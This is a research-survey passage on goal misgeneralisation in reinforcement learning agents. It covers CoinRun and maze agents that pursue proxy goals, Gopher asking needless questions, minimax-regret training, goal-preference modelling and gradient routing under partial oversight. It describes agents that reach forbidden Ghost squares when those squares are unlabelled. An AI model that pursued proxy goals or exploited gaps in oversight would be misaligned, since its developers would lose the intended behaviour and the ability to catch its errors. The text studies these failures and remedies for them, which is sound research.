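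Both replies support drawing a limited conclusion from maze agents. If an agent makes an error despite training on unlimited levels, then training on fresh examples doesn't always prevent that kind of error. Whether a given language model makes the error depends on what else it has trained on.

### Methods that need unlimited tasks

Testing a method only on unlimited tasks can make it seem to work better than it would with only a few tasks. Zhao, Alver and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe Skipper, an agent that plans a route by imagining points along the way and estimating how hard it is to get from one to the next. They train it on a small, fixed set of tasks, then test it on different tasks that need the same basic skills.

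*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares Skipper with other agents while varying the number of training tasks, with 20 runs for each condition. One of these agents does no planning and learns only which actions tend to lead to reward. It could match Skipper only when every episode was a different task.

A researcher who had tested the two agents only in the infinite-data regime would have concluded that planning makes little difference. That conclusion may be right for someone whose simulator can generate new tasks with almost no effort, but it would be wrong for a robot that has to learn in a few real buildings, and perhaps for a language model trained on a short list of prompts.

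In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues accepted that a score on unlimited levels is a reasonable stand-in for a test of generalisation. But they warned that methods that learn faster on unlimited levels won't always generalise better from a fixed set, and they preferred to compare methods on 500 fixed levels. Nakkiran and colleagues later found that how fast image classifiers learned on fresh data often did predict the test error of classifiers that reused their data. In the comparison with Skipper, however, results on fresh tasks would have been a misleading guide to results from small training sets.

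Results from agents trained on few levels can be misleading about pretraining. Dropout reduced the performance gap between training levels and new ones for agents trained on 500 CoinRun levels, but it made language models worse in the single-pass pretraining runs of Liu and colleagues. This is a good reason to give small agents a new level every episode when using them to draw conclusions about pretraining.

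### Direct tests on language models

Arguing by analogy is least risky when researchers can repeat the experiment on a language model, as Cullen and colleagues did for shutdown. They turned their gridworlds into short descriptions, each with five possible courses of action, and fine-tuned a language model on 400 such prompts. On new prompts, the model divided its choices almost evenly between the running times, scoring 0.96 where 1 is a perfectly even split, and it always collected the best coin available. The gridworld agents scored about 0.75 on both measures.

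These scores show that the training method can work on a language model, which the gridworld results alone could not. They don't show that the language model generalised better than the gridworld agents, because picking one of five written options is much easier than finding a way through a gridworld.

Lampinen and colleagues tested the language model Chinchilla on a game they had also given to their agents. Objects in the game differ in colour, shape and texture, and only one of these properties matters in each episode. The player can make an object unique in one property, then choose it and see whether there is a reward. In the last round, the player can't change any objects and has to pick the one that is unique in the property that matters.

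Chinchilla was not fine-tuned for the game. Its prompt contained four example games in which only two of the three properties mattered, and it then had to play a game that depended on the third. It could do this when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning, most reliably when they included both. The agents also learned the game much better when they had to predict explanations during training.

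The results agree, but they don't show that the agents and the language model learned in the same way. The agents practised the game over a long training run, while Chinchilla had only a prompt and what it had learned from its pretraining text. Lampinen and colleagues point out that such text contains many accounts of people trying something, seeing what happens and explaining why, such as scientific articles and descriptions of debugging. Their agents' training data also combined actions, outcomes and explanations, and this similarity probably supports the comparison more than the absence of repeated episodes does.

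## Wrong generalisation that unlimited fresh episodes do not prevent

An agent that gets a new level in every episode can still learn the wrong goal. Suppose the intended goal and some other goal require the same moves in every level made by the program that generates them. The agent then earns the same rewards whichever goal it pursues, and more levels from the same program would not change that.

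Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, define this failure by what a trained system does in a new situation. The system still has the abilities it needs for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits a different goal. ("Goal" is only a description of behaviour here. The network need not contain anything that represents one.)

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, it could sometimes follow a partner bot that visited them in the right order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a failure of competence. When they gave it a partner that always took a wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully past the obstacles and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It kept following even though it could observe the penalties.

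### Coins and cheese in fixed places

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation uses the game CoinRun, where the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

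Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and 100 million generated levels. Their ten agents also ran to the end and usually missed a coin placed in the middle. The researchers made the coin invisible to test whether the agents were pursuing it at all. The scores hardly changed, so the agents had probably run into the coins they collected by chance.

The researchers then changed the program to place the coin 80, 90 or 100 percent of the way along the level. Agents trained on these levels went for the coin wherever it was, even in parts of the level where it had never been during training. The number of available levels was the same as before, but in about two thirds of them the coin was no longer at the end.

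Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when its position was random in just 2 percent of the training levels. They also tested a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Widening the area where the cheese could appear during training helped, but the mouse still relied on location until the area was quite large.

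This failure is consistent with the guarantee that fresh data gives, which covers only new levels from the same program. Fresh levels may even help make the failure possible. Langosco and colleagues suggest two necessary conditions for it. The training levels must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new places, and some other goal must match the intended one in training but not in the test. More fresh levels help to meet the first condition but don't affect the second. These agents were skilled enough to reach the wrong place in a new level, which an agent that had memorised a hundred levels probably could not have done.

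Shah and colleagues found a similar error in a language model, although they used a prompt instead of training. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-weight model, ten example dialogues about evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Every example had exactly two unknowns, and the computer in the dialogue asked for each value before it answered. The model generalised correctly to expressions with one or three unknowns. But when asked to evaluate $6 + 2$, it first asked "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something before answering", and more examples with two unknowns would have too.

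### Situations that come too late

Some of the missing situations arise only after an agent has been successful for a while, regardless of where the program puts things.

In Monster Gridworld, another of Shah and colleagues' environments, the agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. An apple gives a reward of +1 and contact with a monster gives −1. If the agent is carrying a shield, contact destroys the shield and the monster, with no penalty. The best strategy is therefore to concentrate on shields while monsters remain, then collect only apples.

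The researchers trained one group of agents in 25-step episodes. Monsters were almost always present throughout these episodes, so an agent that always preferred shields to apples would have done well. In 200-step tests, the agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Their behaviour fell somewhere between the intended goal and a constant preference for shields, as they did not ignore apples completely. The reward was correct throughout, since no agent ever received any reward for picking up a shield.

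Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which point its performance had stopped changing. For agents trained in 25-step episodes, that is 120 million episodes. Agents trained in 100-step episodes did not have the problem and behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps, although 3 billion steps would have given them only 30 million episodes. They learned the right behaviour from a quarter as many episodes because their episodes continued after the monsters had gone.

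Tree Gridworld has no episodes at all. The agent lives permanently in a 10-by-10 grid with at most ten trees and gets a reward of +1 for each tree it chops down. When $n$ trees are left, the probability that a new one grows is

$$\max\left(10^{-6},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 11}\right)$$

This is about 0.29 with nine trees left, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. To get the most reward over time, the agent has to chop less when trees are scarce.

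At first the agent moved randomly and rarely chopped anything, so there were usually about ten trees. Chopping faster always brought more reward then, and the agent's experience fitted both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". As it became competent, it chopped down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the grid it trained in. It then received almost no reward for a long time. The agent eventually learned to leave the last few trees alone, and by the end of the run most grids had between six and nine trees.

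This stream of experience is endless, but the agent's own behaviour changes the distribution, so it does not belong to the infinite-data regime. The agent rarely encountered situations with one or two trees left until it was good enough at chopping to cause them. More experience did correct the mistake, but only because the trees could grow back. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum probability of regrowth to zero, the agent still destroyed all the trees and never recovered.

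### When the separating levels are rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study the case in which training includes only a few levels that separate the two goals. They call the intended goal the true goal and the other the proxy goal, and scale returns between 0 and 1.

A level does not distinguish the goals if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return on the true goal. A share $\alpha$ of training levels and a share $\beta$ of deployment levels are $C$-distinguishing, and the rest do not distinguish the goals. Since training rarely finds the exact optimum, any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best counts as a possible result of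 training.

The theorem says that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, one of these possible results is a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. Writing $V$ for its average return on the true goal and $V^*$ for the best possible, the policy satisfies

$$V^*_{\text{train}} - V_{\text{train}} \le \alpha \le \varepsilon, \qquad V^*_{\text{deploy}} - V_{\text{deploy}} > \beta C$$

For example, suppose a mouse has to find cheese, which is in the top left corner in 99 percent of the training mazes, so $\alpha = 0.01$. In deployment, the cheese is always somewhere else, so $\beta = 1$. Let $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $C = 0.5$.

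A mouse that always takes the best route to the corner gets the highest possible return in 99 percent of the training mazes. In the remaining 1 percent it loses at most the whole return of 1, so its average loss is at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best average return could therefore produce this mouse. In deployment it loses more than 0.5 on average. If the best possible average return is 0.9 in both settings, the mouse scores at least 0.89 in training and less than 0.4 in deployment.

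More episodes would not change these figures, because $V_{\text{train}}$ has no sampling error to remove. It is the mouse's exact average return over the training distribution, which is what the mouse would average over infinitely many mazes. The mouse's score of 0.89 is therefore an accurate estimate of how it will do on new mazes from the same program.

Longer training could still help by bringing the policy closer to the best possible return, which would reduce $\varepsilon$. The mouse that always goes to the corner loses more than $C$ in each distinguishing maze, so its average loss in training is more than $\alpha C$, or 0.005. A training method that always got within 0.005 of the best return would rule out this policy. But if the cheese were in the corner in every training maze, $\alpha$ would be 0 and even perfect optimisation would allow the wrong goal.

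The theorem shows that a policy with the wrong goal can be good enough to pass, but it does not show whether training will find that policy instead of a better one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games. The standard method, domain randomisation, generates a new batch of levels for every update. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents only on distinguishing levels.

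| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed with domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the agent gets a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. Ordinary training levels have three keys and ten chests, so every key is worth collecting. In levels with ten keys and three chests, an agent that learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time collecting more than it can use.

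The 2 percent that was enough in CoinRun lies between these thresholds, so a threshold measured in one game is a poor guide to the threshold in another.

With longer training in Cheese on a Dish, agents gradually stopped going for the wrong object after more than 200 million steps when the cheese and the dish were apart in one training level in 1,000. This fits the theorem, since longer training should reduce $\varepsilon$. When such levels were rarer, even 1,500 million steps didn't solve the problem. If an episode takes 100 steps, a run of that length has 15 million episodes, and at a rate of one in 10,000, the cheese and the dish would be apart in about 1,500 of them. The agent would see plenty of relevant examples, but they would have little effect on its average return.

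### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has most room to improve. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best possible return there and the policy's own:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta)$$

An adversary, which in practice is another part of the training program, chooses a distribution of levels $\Lambda$ on which the average regret is as high as possible. Training then looks for the policy with the lowest regret against this adversary:

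$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G(\pi; \Lambda)$$

The second theorem states that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on every distribution of levels that the adversary could choose. The proof relies on the agent being able to see which level it is in, so that a single policy could act optimally in every level and have zero regret. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each of these distributions.

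In the mouse example, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese away from the corner. A mouse that still went to the corner would have an average regret of more than 0.5, far above the tolerance of 0.02. The share of such mazes in the original training distribution, $\alpha$, no longer matters.

The guarantee requires that the adversary can produce levels that separate the goals, and that the reward is correct in those levels. If the developer's program can only put the coin at the end, the adversary has no such level to choose. A reward written for ordinary levels may also be wrong in strange ones. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole level and that the adversary finds the worst distribution. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove weaker versions without these last two assumptions.

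An adversary that selects the levels where the agent's return is lowest tends to choose impossible ones, such as levels where walls completely surround the cheese, because no policy can do well in them. When the researchers tried this in Cheese in the Corner, in most conditions about 80 percent of the levels that the adversary stored were impossible, compared with about 18 percent of ordinary generated levels. The agents did not even learn to reach cheese in the corner. Selecting levels by regret avoids this problem because regret is zero in an impossible level.

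Existing regret-based methods only approximate the theory. One, a form of prioritised level replay, samples levels from the training distribution, stores those with the highest estimated regret and trains on the stored levels. Another, ACCEL, also makes random changes to the stored levels to create similar ones. Both fall outside the infinite-data regime because they train on stored levels repeatedly and choose them according to the agent's current weaknesses.

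Despite this repetition, these methods usually did better than training on new levels in every batch. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods taught the mouse to find the cheese when 1 percent of the original levels separated the goals, while domain randomisation needed about 10 percent. ACCEL was the strongest method when the researchers calculated the best possible return in each level exactly, and it then resisted goal misgeneralisation in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

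Regret can be calculated exactly in a small maze but not in most realistic tasks, so the researchers also tested an estimate, which subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has ever achieved in that level. This estimate can be far too low when the agent has never done well. If the best possible return is 0.9 but the agent has always got 0.3, the estimated regret is 0 instead of 0.6. In Keys and Chests, the distinguishing levels had so few chests that the agent was unlikely to get a high return by chance. With the estimate, ACCEL did worse there than domain randomisation.

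When no training level distinguished the goals, the regret-based methods normally failed too. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. In a further experiment, ACCEL could create distinguishing levels, for instance by moving the cheese to a random place, and it then worked even with $\alpha = 0$ because its changes supplied the levels that were missing.

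### Which goal an agent learns

If no training level separates two goals, the agent's preference between them has to come from something other than the rewards, possibly the way the agent sees the level. In Cheese on a Dish, each observation was a stack of grids marking where things were, with six grids for the dish and one for the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a single grid for the dish as well, agents trained by domain randomisation were fairly resistant to going for the wrong object, even when few levels separated the two. Adding more copies of the dish grid made this failure much more common, although the copies contained no new information.

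Brown and Young studied such preferences systematically in mazes that were new in every episode. They trained 12 agents to reach one object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, which gave 96 more agents. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They then placed every agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects were green or had shapes that never occurred as training goals.

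The agents' choices in these tests were fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between two objects. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often.

The feature of the training goal that an agent went on to pursue depended on how salient it was. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the least influence, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

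The general bias towards shape in these experiments doesn't hold for all agents. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem, which had the right colour but the wrong shape, in 89 percent of cases. The particular shapes and colours, and how the network processes them, seem to matter more than any general preference for one kind of feature.

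Goals from the first stage of training also persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds much more than an agent trained only on the red cross did.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model, which they call latent policy gradients. A simplified version gives every feature a value, starting at 0, and takes an object's value to be the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object raises the values of its two features equally until they add up to 1. The results for three training histories would then be:

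| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the first stage gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. When the second stage begins, a red cross is already worth 0.5 because it is red. The second stage adds only the remaining 0.5, split equally between red and cross. The agent therefore learns to value crosses only half as much as it would have without the first stage, and still prefers diamonds to crosses. If the two stages are reversed, it prefers crosses to diamonds. Once the value of the current goal reaches 1, the gradient is zero and further mazes have no effect.

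In the full model, features can differ in salience, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. Brown and Young fitted it to all 298 of their agents, including some trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze, and it matched the agents' preferences reasonably well. Its average error (KL divergence) was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so earlier stages mattered. A version given both stages but not their order had an error of 0.153. Order therefore explains little of the overall variation, though it can matter a great deal for a particular pair of goals that share a feature.

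Brown and Young trained each agent from only one random seed and used only one type of network, so the details may not carry over to other systems. They also note that much longer training might weaken the effects of salience and earlier goals, although their model gives no reason to expect this when the new mazes never penalise the old preference.

### Discarding episodes that nobody can label

A program can generate every kind of level and still give an agent misleading training data if the developer discards some episodes because of what happened in them. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a five-by-five grid where the agent should go to a square marked Diamond and avoid one marked Ghost. The program placed both squares at random for each episode.

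The developer could not always tell which square the agent had reached. At the start of an episode, each of the two squares was independently labelled with probability $p$, called the oversight level. If the agent ended the episode at an unlabelled square, the reward could not depend on whether that square was the Diamond or the Ghost. The agent could see both the squares and the labels.

Training only on episodes whose outcome is known did not fix the problem when the oversight level was below 40 percent. Agents did not learn to go straight to the Diamond, and longer training didn't help. Yet their rewards were all correct: +1 for reaching the Diamond, −1 for reaching the Ghost, and 0 for reaching neither within 32 steps.

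The number of episodes was not the problem. Training lasted 328 million steps, or at least 10 million episodes, and such a small grid has only tens of thousands of possible arrangements, even counting the labels. The agent would have seen each one many times.

Whether an episode is discarded depends on what the agent does. Suppose the oversight level is 10 percent and the agent reaches one of the squares in 50 of 100 episodes. The developer keeps about 5 of those, along with all 50 episodes in which the agent reached neither square. Only 9 percent of the training episodes then end at a square, compared with half of all the episodes played. When the Diamond is unlabelled, which is 90 percent of the time, the developer discards every episode in which the agent reaches it, so the agent can never get a reward in these layouts.

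Cloud and colleagues compared this with random thinning, in which the developer could see every outcome but kept only a random share of the episodes, equal to the oversight level. In the example above, that would leave about 10 episodes out of 100 instead of 55. Agents trained on the thinned data still learned nearly optimal behaviour. Random thinning reduces the amount of data but leaves the distribution unchanged, so with an unlimited supply of episodes it only slows training.

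The same bias could arise in reinforcement learning of language models. If a program can check only short answers and the developer drops the rest, the training data will contain too few long answers. New prompts will not correct this as long as the developer filters them the same way.

Keeping the unlabelled episodes and guessing their rewards can be worse. Cloud and colleagues also trained agents with a reward of +1 for reaching any unlabelled square. These agents learned to avoid a labelled Ghost but go to an unlabelled one whenever it was closer than the Diamond. The agents did what the reward favoured, and the reward was wrong, so this was not goal misgeneralisation.

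Cloud and colleagues' method, gradient routing, uses all the episodes but controls which part of the network learns from each. The network has one module for the Diamond and one for the Ghost. When the agent reaches a labelled square, only the matching module learns from the episode. Unlabelled episodes update the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers switch off the Ghost module. With an oversight level of 5 percent, the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained by the other two feasible methods with six times as much oversight. They still walked onto the Ghost when it lay on the shortest path to the Diamond. Random thinning therefore gave better results in the long run, but that method requires labels that the developer doesn't have.
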